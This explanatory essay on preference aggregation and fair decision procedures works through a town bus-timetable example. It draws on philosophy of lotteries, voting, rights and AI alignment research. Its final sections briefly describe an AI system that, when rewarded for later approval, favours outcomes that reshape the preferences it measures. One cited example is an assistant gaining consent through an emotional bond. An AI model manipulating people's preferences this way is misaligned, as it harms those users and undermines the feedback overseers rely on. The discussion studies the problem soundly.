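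Related decisions create a similar problem. If the council draws one resident to choose the timetable and another to decide when the depot is open, it may end up with night buses and a depot that closes at ten. Using the same resident for both decisions avoids this, because she will normally want them to fit together, but it also makes more depend on one draw.

The timetable has to be the same for everyone, so the council can only draw one for each period. With independent monthly draws, the chance that the night workers go six months in a row without C is 0.75⁶, or 17.8%. They can expect three months of C in a year, but there is about a 16% chance that they will get one or none. Their expected utility before each draw is always 3.3, but in months when C isn't drawn, they still lack the service they need to get home.

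A fixed rotation gives the same shares without the long gaps. Over 20 months, the council could run A 11 times, B four times and C five times, with C in every fourth month. The groups' average utilities over each cycle would be 5.3, 4.7 and 3.3, as in the draw, but night workers would never wait more than three months and could plan around the dates. If the shares didn't divide so evenly into months, the council could run whichever timetable was furthest behind its share each month.

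Rotation doesn't work for decisions that are made only once, such as where a council should build a depot. Even when rotation is possible, rounding can bring back the incentive to misreport. If the council has to fit the shares into a 12-month cycle, one resident's answer usually changes nothing but occasionally shifts a whole month from one option to another, so she may do better by naming her second choice when it is close to gaining a month.

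Both methods also assume that the values of individual months can be added together. Someone who needs a night bus to keep her job may get little from one that runs every fourth month, so 10 may overstate what C is worth to her in a rotation. The balanced timetable is worth only 4 to her, but she gets that every month. Before dividing the months between timetables, the council should find out which services lose their value if they run only in some months.

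## Judging whether a lottery is a fair way to decide

To show that it is fair to run night buses in a quarter of the months because a quarter of residents want them, the council needs a reason to think that it owes each group a share of the months. Moral philosophers have mostly looked for such reasons in starker cases, such as one kidney for two patients or one boat for two groups of drowning people.

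### Claims and chances

The philosopher John Broome bases his theory of fairness on claims. A person has a claim to a good when somebody owes it to her in particular, as a hospital owes treatment to its patients. It isn't enough that giving it to her would be useful. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that claims create two requirements, to satisfy them and to do so in proportion to their strength. Broome counts only proportionality as fairness.

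This implies, strangely, that if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital that destroyed it would treat them with perfect fairness. Broome doesn't think the hospital should do that, because fairness is one good among others and the benefit of a transplant can outweigh it. Giving the kidney to either patient is unavoidably somewhat unfair, but drawing lots reduces the unfairness. Only one patient gets the kidney, but both had the same chance of it, so the hospital has treated their claims equally in one respect. A lottery is therefore less fair than destroying the kidney and fairer than giving it to whichever patient the surgeon prefers.

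Broome calls the chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim, and philosophers disagree about what he means. Some take a chance to be a portion of the good, as if each patient received half a kidney. Piller points out that nothing is left over when two people split a loaf, but after two patients split the chances, one of them still gets a whole kidney. He thinks Broome means only that equal chances partly meet the requirements of fairness. If chances are portions of the good, a night worker who has lost six monthly draws has received something every month. If Piller is right, she has received nothing, though the council has treated her fairly in one respect.

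When claims differ in strength, proportionality seems to require a weighted lottery. Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, found this implausible. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life, another needs it to save his little finger, and a life is about a thousand times as important as a little finger. A weighted lottery would give the medicine to the man about once in a thousand draws. Hooker saw nothing unfair in skipping the lottery and giving the medicine to the woman who would otherwise die.

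Piller thinks Broome can agree. He imagines two colleagues who finish a job early, but only one can go home. If their claims are 51% and 49%, sending home the one who did slightly more work would cut the other's chance from 49% to zero, while a draw risks little because the claims are so close. If their claims are 90% and 10%, skipping the draw takes only a 10% chance from the weaker claimant, while holding it risks rewarding someone who did a ninth as much work. Weighted lotteries are therefore fair overall only when claims are similar. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, goes further and puts fair outcomes strictly ahead of fair chances. On that view, even the colleague with a 51% claim should go home without a draw, and a lottery can decide only between equally fair outcomes.

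### Whether the numbers count

In 1977, John Taurek asked what a rescuer should do if she can save either five people or one other person. He would toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance of being saved. He argued that harms to different people don't add up to a larger harm, because each person can lose only her own life and nobody suffers the total.

Most philosophers would save the five. Derek Parfit replied to Taurek that each person counts equally, and that this is why larger numbers count for more. T. M. Scanlon argued that the extra people in the larger group could reasonably object to a coin toss. The odds would be 50–50 with one person on each side and would stay 50–50 if four more people joined one side, so the presence of those four would make no difference.

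Other philosophers would weight the chances by the size of each group. One way is to draw one of the six names and save that person's whole group, which gives each of the five a 5/6 chance of being saved and the sixth person a 1/6 chance. Saunders defends this kind of lottery against Scanlon's criticisms in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, while Adams argues in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* that it fails to treat each person with equal moral respect. On average, the coin toss saves 3 people, the weighted draw about 4.3, and the rule of helping the greater number 5.

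In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) agrees with Taurek that a coin toss is the only fair procedure. He still thinks the rescuer should save the five without tossing, because the greater good overrides fairness.

Taurek made an exception for people who had agreed on a rule in advance. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe his example of islanders who buy a boat together. Suppose the islanders move around unpredictably, and a volcano erupts when eighty of them are at one end of the island and twenty at the other. Each had an 80% chance of being in the larger group, so they all had reason to agree beforehand that the captain should save as many as possible. A bus service that residents pay for together resembles the boat, except that commuters and night workers don't swap places at random. A night worker knows she will be in the smaller group, so she has no such reason to agree. If residents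 did swap at random, they would be in the position of Harsanyi's impartial judge and would have reason to agree on C, even though most of them rank A first.

Broome's theory doesn't specify what residents have a claim to, so we have to decide that before applying these views to the timetable. If each has a claim to an equal say, all hundred claims are equally strong. If each has a claim to a usable bus service, the strength of her claim presumably depends on how much she has at stake. The gap between a resident's best and worst timetable is 2 points for a commuter, 3 for a daytime user and 10 for a night worker. A draw weighted by individual claims would therefore give A, B and C chances in the ratio 2:3:10.

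| View | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Commuters | Daytime users | Night workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.00 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.85 |
| Chances weighted by numbers | 55% | 20% | 25% | 5.30 | 4.70 | 3.30 | 4.68 |
| Help the greater number | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 4.30 |
| Chances weighted by individual claims | 13% | 20% | 67% | 4.47 | 3.87 | 7.47 | 5.10 |

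The last row ignores the size of each group, because fairness in Broome's sense doesn't add claims together. C would have a 67% chance even if the town had only one night worker. Broome would then weigh fairness against the total benefit. Always running C gives an average of 5.30, which is higher than any row in the table. By Piller's reasoning, always running C might also be fairer than a draw, because the night workers' individual claims are so much stronger than anyone else's.

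The weights depend on the common scale of utilities, and some critics think nobody could calculate them accurately in real cases. If a doctor can save either one person's arm or another person's finger, Piller estimates that the person with the injured arm should have a 75% to 98% chance of being treated. If nobody can be more precise than that, he suggests, the doctor could pick a number from that range at random and use it as the weight.

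### Groups that lose every vote

If the council votes every month, the 55 commuters win every time, and the other 45 residents' votes never affect the timetable. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes the same problem in a group of nine people, where five always vote together and the other four have no influence on the result. He compares asking such a minority to accept majority rule with asking someone to settle a dispute by tossing a biased coin. Luxembourg was in the same position in 1958, when the weighted voting system of the European Economic Community gave it no power.

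Saunders proposes an alternative called lottery voting, which works like the random dictatorship described earlier. The name comes from Amar (1984), who suggested the method for electing representatives.

Saunders argues that voters should have equal influence over decisions, which is different from being equally satisfied with them. Suppose three quarters of a town always prefer the cheapest option and a quarter always prefer the most attractive one. Over four decisions, majority rule gives the larger group all four, which seems unfair. Tossing a coin each time would give each group about two, which seems too many for a quarter of the town. Proportionality would give the larger group three and the smaller group one.

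Majority rule does satisfy people more often in total. If five people outvote three on eight decisions, people get their way 40 times. If the five make five of the decisions and the three make the other three, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets her way at least three times.

This argument doesn't apply to every minority. When alliances shift from issue to issue, people who lose one vote can expect to win another, and Amar and Saunders both think majority rule is most appealing in those conditions. A lottery would then often satisfy fewer people without making the system much fairer.

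Even for a persistent minority, a lottery isn't the only remedy. Groups could take turns, but Saunders thinks this would be impractical because membership of the groups can change and each group would try to schedule important decisions for its own turn. Neither problem arises with the timetable, because the groups are stable and the same decision comes up every month. The council can also divide the year into months, unlike a kidney that two patients need, so it has less reason to give people chances instead of actual shares.

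A compromise is also possible. Majority rule can produce one if the options lie on a line and people prefer those closer to their own position, because the median voter's favourite then wins. That voter is often a moderate, but in this town is a commuter, so A wins instead of the balanced timetable. Night workers would do better under B than under a lottery. But if they get B only because the commuters are generous, they still have no influence, and the commuters could go back to A the following month.

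One possible drawback of lottery voting is that a group with some chance of getting everything it wants may refuse to settle for half. In the town, the commuters would turn down B, which gives them 5 points, because they can expect 5.3 from the draw. Under majority rule they get 6, so they would lose a full point by accepting B, compared with 0.3 under the draw. Replacing the monthly vote with a draw would therefore make a compromise easier to reach, because the other groups would have to offer the commuters less for accepting B.

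Abizadeh draws a different conclusion in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*. He argues that institutions that limit majorities, such as federalism, can be democratic because majority rule leaves persistent minorities with less power. A council could apply this idea by giving night workers control of a small budget for night transport, but it would first have to identify the group. Amar observed that people rarely think of political minorities such as libertarians and socialists as victims of majority rule, because demographic categories don't capture them. Under lottery voting, nobody has to decide which minorities deserve protection.

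### Objections to deciding by chance

Lotteries can treat like cases differently. Two towns with identical residents could hold the same draw and end up with different timetables. A series of draws may also produce policies that don't fit together. Saunders replies that majorities can be inconsistent too. Different majorities might vote to lower taxes, to spend more on education and to spend more on defence, even if the government can afford only two of the three. Voters can decide closely linked questions in a single ballot, or learn one result before voting on the next.

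These replies work for policies a community chooses for itself, but not for decisions about individual entitlements. If two residents qualify for a disabled person's bus pass and the council can afford both passes, drawing lots would deny one of them a pass for no good reason. Broome's argument gives the council a reason to draw lots only when it can't meet both claims.

A lottery can also make planning hard. A night worker can't accept a job if she doesn't know whether there will be a bus home next month. Saunders suggests protecting each decision for a fixed period, whose length voters would choose in a separate ballot at the same time. Since nobody knows which side will win, each voter has to weigh the risk of being stuck with a policy she dislikes against the protection she would want for one she likes. The council could also draw twelve timetables at once and publish them before the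 year begins, which would keep the odds the same and let people plan around the results.

Another complaint is that a draw gives the loser no reason to accept the result. After a majority vote, the council can at least tell her that more people wanted the other option. After a draw, it can tell her that her vote had the same chance as everyone else's and could easily have been drawn, and that a voter deliberately chose the winning option. This doesn't show that the winning timetable is better than hers, but neither does the commuters' majority if they voted for what suits them.

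She also needs to be able to trust the draw. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, discusses a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, that caused a public outcry. He argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. An artificial lottery can also be better than a "natural" one if people suspect the natural one of bias. Harsanyi replied to Diamond that a lottery of life had already given everyone a fair chance. This point about suspected bias weakens his reply, because nobody can check the odds of that lottery.

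Some outcomes are too serious to leave to chance, even when they are unlikely. Under a lottery, a racist party that won 5% of the vote would have a 5% chance of getting its way. Saunders argues that its policies are unacceptable because they are unjust, not because few people support them, so courts should strike them down just as they should under majority rule. Requiring at least 10% support would also keep out extreme options, but it would exclude some small, reasonable groups. He thinks lottery voting works best when the stakes are fairly small and people trust one another, as when friends choose a restaurant.

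Timetable A gives night workers a utility of 0. If that means hospital staff can't get to work, the council should remove A before the draw. Commuters would then vote for B, their second choice, giving B a 75% chance and C a 25% chance. The groups' expected utilities would be 4.75, 5.25 and 5.50, and average utility would rise from 4.68 to 5.04. In this case, removing A would also raise the lowest of any group's expected utility, from 3.3 to 4.75.

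### Disagreement about what is true

So far, the residents have disagreed about what they want, but they might also disagree about a fact, such as whether an old bridge can carry a bus. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time and judges independently. Among three people, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Among 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A randomly chosen member is right only 60% of the time, so choosing by lottery would waste most of what the group knows.

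This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 2% of the time. A randomly chosen member would be right 40% of the time, but for the bridge the council should ask an engineer. If everyone relies on the same newspaper, their votes contain no more information than one person's. Saunders notes that the theorem can still hold if some people are more often wrong than right, or if there are more than two options, but he doubts that most political decisions meet even these weaker conditions.

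Votes alone don't show which kind of disagreement people have. One commuter may vote for A because it suits her, while another votes for it because he thinks it is best for the town. Staff could ask each resident which timetable would be most useful to her and which one she thinks the town should run.

It's less clear how to treat moral disagreements, such as whether small benefits to 55 commuters can justify leaving 25 people without a service. If moral questions have correct answers, people are right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent, the jury theorem is a reason to follow the majority. If there are no correct answers, moral disagreement is more like a conflict between preferences, and the argument for giving everyone influence applies.

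Even if there are correct answers, the majority may not be a good guide to them. People who grow up in the same society often share moral mistakes, as when large majorities accepted slavery. There may also be several acceptable answers. Saunders believes that there are right and wrong answers about justice, but they often leave a choice open. If a policy can divide five units of benefit between two groups of equal size, justice might not determine which group should get three and which two. A fair draw between these options doesn't risk choosing a wrong answer.

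### Uncertainty between moral theories

A planner may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose she is 60% confident that the council should maximise average utility and 40% confident that it should follow maximin. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty have proposed several ways to decide.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended **following the most likely theory**, which here means choosing C. This gives the other theory no weight, however much is at stake under it. The result can also depend on how finely she divides the theories. If she distinguishes two versions of the average-utility theory and gives each a 30% probability, maximin becomes the most likely theory and the rule selects B, although her total confidence in average utility hasn't changed.

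William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended weighting theories by their probabilities, at least when their scores are comparable. If the planner takes the average and lowest utilities at face value, B scores 0.6 × 4.95 + 0.4 × 4, or 4.57, and C scores 4.38, so B wins. If she rescales each theory so that its worst timetable scores 0 and its best scores 1, B scores 0.79 and C scores 0.90, so C wins. Comparing scores between theories therefore raises the same problem as comparing utilities between people.

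Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed **bargaining between theories** in an imaginary parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates can give way on questions that matter little to their theory in return for support on questions that matter more. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a version that uses Nash bargaining. The planner takes each theory's gain over a fallback option, raises it to the power of the theory's probability, and multiplies the results. This needs no common scale, but the choice can depend on the fallback. If the town keeps A when bargaining fails, C wins by 1.55 to 1.34. If it ends up with no buses and everyone's utility is 0, B wins by 4.55 to 4.22.

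Bostrom also suggested that delegates should bargain as if the parliament would draw one of their votes at random, so that the 51% who represent one theory couldn't ignore the rest. The parliament would actually choose the option with the most votes. The planner has much less reason to hold a real lottery between theories than between people. A moral theory has no claims of its own, so she doesn't treat maximin unfairly if she never follows it. But if 40% of residents believe in maximin, she may owe them some influence over the timetable even if she thinks they are wrong.

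### When a lottery is defensible

A lottery is easiest to defend when people have similarly strong claims to something the council can't give to everyone, divide or share out over time. The council should be willing to defend any option that wins, so it has to remove unjust or disastrous ones before the draw. The disagreement should be about what people want, or about a question that evidence and argument leave open. If the council picks a vote at random instead of giving each option the same chance, the case for a lottery is strongest where the same group would otherwise lose every time. People must also be able to check the draw and learn the result early enough to plan around it.

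The monthly timetable doesn't meet these conditions, because the council can rotate timetables or run the balanced one. The choice of site for a new bus depot could meet them. Suppose two neighbourhoods of about the same size have equally suitable sites, their residents object about equally to the noise, and no site between them is acceptable. The council can build only one depot, so tossing a coin in public would be fairer than choosing the neighbourhood whose residents complain less effectively.

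## Deciding which preferences count and keeping the model current

Before the council uses a preference distribution, it has to decide which preferences should count. Suppose ten of the town's residents want fewer buses in one district because they dislike the people who live there, and another ten oppose a new route because they wrongly believe an old bridge can't carry a bus. A distribution that matches the town exactly will include the preferences of all twenty. If the council draws residents at random, it will sometimes act on these preferences, and if it averages utilities, it will count them every time.

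### Mistaken, malicious and external preferences

Harsanyi would leave some of what people say they want out of his weighted sum. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he separates a person's actual preferences from her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that can't help him. Ron's informed preference is for the medicine that works, and Harsanyi would count that one. He also excludes preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception, such as a taste someone claims because it is fashionable.

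Counting informed preferences deals with the bridge. If an engineer finds that the bridge is strong enough, the council can count what the ten residents would want if they knew that. But Harsanyi admits that an observer can correct people's beliefs only with the best information she has, so two observers may assign the same person different informed preferences. He also insists that the standard must remain the person's own values. So a planner who thinks people should walk more can't treat their wish for a bus as a mistake.

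Better information won't remove malice. In 1977 Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and spite, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Excluding them could change the town's decision. Suppose each commuter gets 2 extra points from timetable A because it leaves the night workers stranded. A's average rises from 4.30 to 5.40, above C's 5.30, so a council that counts the spite cancels the night buses.

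Harsanyi's exclusion of spiteful preferences fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. Heath (1988) quotes his rule that a sympathetic observer must judge consequences by the attitudes and desires of the people affected, which Heath compares to the Golden Rule. An observer who ignores spite doesn't fully follow this rule. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill explains why she should ignore it, but that appeal is an extra moral premise that doesn't follow from his theorem.

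As BLTC Research explains on its website about utilitarianism, Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He thought only personal preferences should count, because external ones lead to double counting. Your wish to be rich and mine each count once, but if my wish that you be poor also counts, I influence your share as well as mine.

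Dworkin's rule excludes kind preferences as well as spiteful ones. If each daytime user would be 3 points happier with C because it gets night workers home safely, counting that happiness would raise C's average by 0.6. The night workers would then have more influence than an equally needy group that nobody cared about. Harsanyi's 1977 exclusion would still have counted kind preferences, but a note in his later paper excludes all external preferences from the social utility function.

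One objection to excluding external preferences is that some people care more about others than about themselves. A parent who wants a safe bus for her child has an external preference, and leaving it out ignores what matters most to her. As a compromise, the council can use the two survey questions suggested earlier, about what suits each resident and what she thinks is best for the town. It can add up the answers to the first question and treat the answers to the second as arguments about which rule to use.

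Anonymous comparisons don't reveal spite, since the commuters rank A first with or without it. Staff could offer a commuter a timetable that suits her slightly better than A and also includes a night bus. If she still picks A, she may fit the definition in Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, which is being willing to make others worse off even when it makes oneself worse off too. But she may dislike noise at night. The test also misses anyone whose spite is weaker than her wish for a better timetable. And once residents know that the council ignores spite, they can describe their spite as a concern for quiet streets.

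### Rights that no vote can override

If the council relies on rights, it doesn't have to examine anyone's motives. It lists what no timetable may do, removes any timetable that does something on the list, and applies its aggregation rule to the rest. Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game because they beat ordinary claims about the general welfare. If night workers have a right to some way of getting home, the council removes timetable A, no matter how much the commuters enjoy it or why.

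In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it, but a developer could still give copyright holders a veto, on the principle that people who respect one another take claims of ownership seriously.

A right has to work as a limit, not as a large penalty. Suppose the council subtracts 200 points from A's total utility because A leaves the night workers without a service. Without the penalty, A has the highest total once there are more than 120 commuters, if the other groups stay the same size. The penalty only raises that number to 320. A limit rules A out however many commuters move in.

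Rights cover only the harms that somebody thought to list, and they can conflict, as when people who live along the night route claim a right to sleep. They also leave most of the decision open, because the council still has to choose between B and C after removing A.

### Norms and floors instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target even after a designer has removed the bad ones. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things, not the final authority. When an annotator picks the less harmful of two answers, she is applying a standard, and she may not care which answer the model gives. If most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic phrase, averaging their judgments gives a bad estimate of how harmful it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest developers might choose annotators from the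 people most directly affected, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming other people. The people affected should negotiate these norms, and ideally each of them could accept the reasons for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this more practical than adding up everyone's preferences, because people can agree on a few requirements without agreeing on how to compare all their utilities.

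They give three answers to the worry that people won't agree. Designers can use norms that people would hypothetically accept, people can run separate systems that have little effect on others, and where systems cause harm, the parties have reason to negotiate at least minimal safety standards. The second answer doesn't work for a shared timetable, and the first requires someone to judge what people would accept. The groups might all agree that nobody should be left without a usable service. That would rule out A, as the right did, but it wouldn't settle the choice between B and C.

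In the workshop paper *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that negotiation between people with harmful values may endorse those values. They want developers to set a floor that no preference can override. Under their proposal, a system's objective is competence, which it must pursue accurately, honestly and lawfully. Above the floor, they would let systems adapt to local customs and to disagreements with no clearly correct side, such as whether to favor growth or conservation.

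Some of their evidence is hard to dismiss. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. A model that reproduced the world's opinions in proportion would recommend hitting children fairly often. They also point out that raters tend to reward agreement more than correction, so a model that learns from approval may repeat its users' mistakes. Other figures are less convincing. In one survey, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone can believe that and still want the practice to end.

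Pluralists reply that someone has to choose the floor, and that the choice will reflect that person's culture. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes a similar problem in evaluation, where a scoring guide that is pluralistic for one group of evaluators may not be for another. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but they say the floor's parts depend on something other than popular opinion. For example, accuracy depends on reality, and competence depends on outcomes.

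This reply works best for accuracy, since nobody needs a vote on how much weight a bridge can carry. It works less well for competence, because someone has to choose the outcome to judge by. Kazeev and Phan note that educational advice could be judged by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they treat that choice as a legitimate disagreement. They use lawfulness to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, which doesn't make the rules just. They report that corporal punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. Developers would need a judgment about harm or equality to reject those practices everywhere, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness don't provide one.

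The floor doesn't protect the night workers either, because the council could run any of the three timetables competently, honestly and within the law. Kazeev and Phan would presumably count the choice as a legitimate disagreement, so the council would still face the same distribution of preferences and need a rule.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Sorensen and colleagues already leave out answers they consider unreasonable, and Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. They still disagree about how much the floor should exclude and who may change it.

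### Rare preferences and wrong ones

Developers might hope to avoid these judgments by removing statistical outliers. Halpern and colleagues propose a test for this as part of their work on pairwise calibration, which requires a weighted set of reward models to split on each pair of options as the population does. They worry that an accurate set could still contain a model with extreme views. They define a model's disagreement score as the chance that it and a randomly chosen person prefer different answers when comparing a random pair. A model is an outlier if its score is higher than

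β × (the lowest score any model could achieve) + γ

where the developer chooses β and γ. In their theorem about removing outliers, β is at least 2 and γ is (β + 1) × √ε, where ε is the set's calibration error. A set that matches the town exactly has no error, so γ is 0.

| Ranking | Residents | Disagreement score | Multiple of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (commuters) | 55 | 31.7% | 1.00 |
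| B, A, C (daytime users) | 20 | 35.0% | 1.11 |
| C, B, A (night workers) | 25 | 68.3% | 2.16 |

The night workers' score is 68.3%, the average of 55%, 75% and 75%, which are the shares of residents who disagree with them on the three pairs. With β = 2, the threshold is 63.3%, so the test removes the model that represents all 25 people who need night buses. The remaining models predict that everyone prefers A to C, but a quarter of the town doesn't. If the council then maximised average utility for the 75 residents still represented, it would run A instead of C, because the averages would be 5.73 for A, 5.27 for B and 3.73 for C.

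Halpern and colleagues prove that outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that a set without them has a calibration error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². With β = 2, neither limit guarantees anything, because the first is 100% of the weight and the second is at least 1, the largest possible error. With β = 11, a perfectly calibrated set loses at most 10% of its weight when outliers are removed, and its error rises to at most 0.01. But the threshold in the town would then be 348%, so no model could be an outlier.

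The theorem is therefore most informative when people largely agree. A model that reverses the best possible ranking has the highest possible disagreement score, which is 100% minus the lowest possible score. With β = 2, that model fails the test only if the lowest possible score is below a third. In MultiPref, one of the datasets Halpern and colleagues used, the average majority was 63%, so even the best model would disagree with about 37% of the votes. The test would therefore remove no models, including one that always chose the less popular answer.

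Even when the test removes something, it can't distinguish a rare need from a rare prejudice. If 25 people ranked the timetables C, B, A because they wanted late buses to keep a hated neighbour awake, their score would also be 68.3%. A prejudice that most people share gets a low score and stays in. Halpern and colleagues present the score as a measure of distance from mainstream judgments, and developers can use it that way. A high score is a good reason to read a model's choices and find out who shares them, but not to delete the model automatically.

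### How preferences change

After the council has decided what to count, the answers go out of date as residents' beliefs and values change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better. Preferences may also adapt to what is available, so a night worker who has never had a bus home may stop wanting one.

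When somebody learns new facts, a system can aim to satisfy her informed preferences. That doesn't help when her values drift or she adapts to a bad situation, because her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. Giving weight to her past, present and future selves brings back the problem of comparing utilities, now within one person.

A preference distribution becomes inaccurate if it isn't updated, just as a utility function does. If a local factory moves 15 commuters to the night shift, the town then has 40 commuters, 20 daytime users and 40 night workers, and the shares preferring A over B, A over C and B over C each fall by 15 percentage points. A distribution that used to match perfectly now has a mean squared error of 0.0225, whereas the crude set of two rankings described earlier had an error of 0.013 when its data were current. A council that still draws from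 the old distribution runs the night buses 25% of the time, although 40% of residents now rank them first.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* credits Klassen and colleagues with the point that a set of responses can be pluralistic at one time and not at another. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any representation of values, including a learned model of preferences, has this weakness once it stops updating from the activity it governs. He adds that new data may not fully solve the problem, because concepts can change too. For example, users may approve an assistant's action only because the assistant has built up an emotional bond with them, a case that the assistant's original definition of consent didn't cover.

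Spizzirri makes a philosophical argument and doesn't show how quickly any particular model becomes unreliable. He also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside, which describes the town's scheduling software fairly well. He is more concerned about autonomous systems whose actions change the world they were designed for.

### How a system changes the preferences it measures

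Even simple scheduling software can change the preferences it measures. Suppose the town runs A for a year, and 11 of the 25 night workers give up and switch to daytime jobs, becoming commuters. The next survey finds 66 commuters and 14 night workers. A council that maximises average utility would have chosen C before, but it would now choose B, which averages 5.06 against 4.64 for C. The new survey is accurate, but night buses look less useful in it partly because the town didn't run them.

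The problem gets worse if designers reward the system for next year's average utility. The system scores 5.30 if it runs timetable C and nobody changes jobs, but 5.80 if it runs A until all 25 night workers become commuters. Training therefore favours A, which drives people out of their jobs, even if the system has no plan to do so.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) mathematically models people whose reward functions can change over time and in response to an AI system. It finds that common practices, including standard reward modelling and the reinforcement learning behind some recommendation systems, most resemble objectives that reward influencing people or locking in their preferences. The analysis does not measure how much any existing product has changed its users.

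Designers could ask people afterwards whether they approve of what happened. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test of this kind, called reflective endorsement, which checks whether a person's later preferences would have favored a readily available alternative. This can catch choices that people enjoy at the time and regret later. But a former night worker may sincerely say she is glad she changed jobs, even though the lack of a bus forced her to. The council can learn something about her life now from her approval, but not whether it treated her fairly.

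A better check is to compare people's preferences with what they would probably have been without the system. The council can keep the survey from before the software started and ask people who changed jobs why. A company with many users can compare those who have used its recommendations with similar people who haven't. Neither comparison is perfect, because other things that affect preferences change too.

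### Asking again without chasing noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that methods for learning moral preferences often rely on a single session, which may be a poor guide if people's views are unstable. Repeating questions at different intervals costs more, but it helps distinguish real change from noise. If residents contradict their earlier answers as often after three days as after a year, most of the variation is probably noise, but if the rate is much higher after a year, many of them have probably changed their minds.

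Sampling also adds noise. Between two random polls of 400 people in a large city, a share of about 25% will typically move by three percentage points even if nobody changes their mind. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a trade-off between updating too slowly, which leaves systems outdated, and updating too quickly, which can make them overreact to passing behaviour or manipulation.

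A simple compromise gives the old estimate a weight of 80% and each new poll 20%. In the long run, this cuts the typical sampling error to about a third of a single poll's. But if the share of night workers jumps from 25% to 40%, the estimate will average only about 32% after three polls and 36% after six. A council that knows a factory has changed its shifts shouldn't wait for the estimate to catch up.

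Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, suggest that society should update a system's goals at regular intervals, as it holds elections. Regular dates stop developers from waiting until public opinion suits them. But updates are expensive, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) points out that if developers have to repeat the whole training process whenever values change, they will delay or skip it. It proposes asking a new set of participants a small, carefully chosen subset of the original questions and reusing the expensive parts of the first training run.

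That saves money but can miss new concerns. If staff only ask about A, B and C, they won't learn that residents would now prefer a minibus they could book by phone. Each round should include a few open questions. The council should revise rights by a slower, separate procedure, because rights that changed after every poll would no longer protect anyone from a temporary majority.

### Checking a deployed system

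*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* reports only limited evidence that explicitly pluralistic objectives improve real-world outcomes. It recommends measuring whether users can find minority views, feel represented and make better decisions.

The council should start by checking who answered. Suppose night workers are 25% of residents but fill in the survey half as often as others, because staff hand it out at midday. They will make up only 14% of the answers. Testing the model on answers held back from the same survey won't reveal the problem, because night workers are underrepresented in those too. Staff need fresh judgments from people they recruit in another way, for example at the hospital when the night shift ends.

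They should then compare the model's predictions with those fresh judgments separately for each group. A model that predicts a 25% preference for C in every district could be exactly right for the whole town even if everyone near the hospital wants C and hardly anyone elsewhere does. Small groups need extra recruits because a random sample of 400 includes only about 20 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. If that group is evenly split on a question, the estimate of its support for either side will typically be off by 11 percentage points.

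The council also needs to track what each group gets, because good predictions don't guarantee good service. It should report both the lowest utility of any group and how far each group is from its best option, since the timetable that is best by one measure may not be best by the other. For a lottery or rotation, it should also record the longest wait for a usable service. Methods that guarantee results for listed groups don't cover people nobody thought to list, such as cleaners who start work at four in the morning.

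An appeals process can bring such people to the council's attention. A resident should be able to correct information about herself, ask why the council discarded her preference, and challenge the rule or the list of rights. Someone with the power to change the timetable has to answer her and publish the reasons. The council shouldn't count appeals as extra votes, because people with more time and confidence will file more of them. If three cleaners say the first bus comes too late, staff should find out how many others have the same problem.
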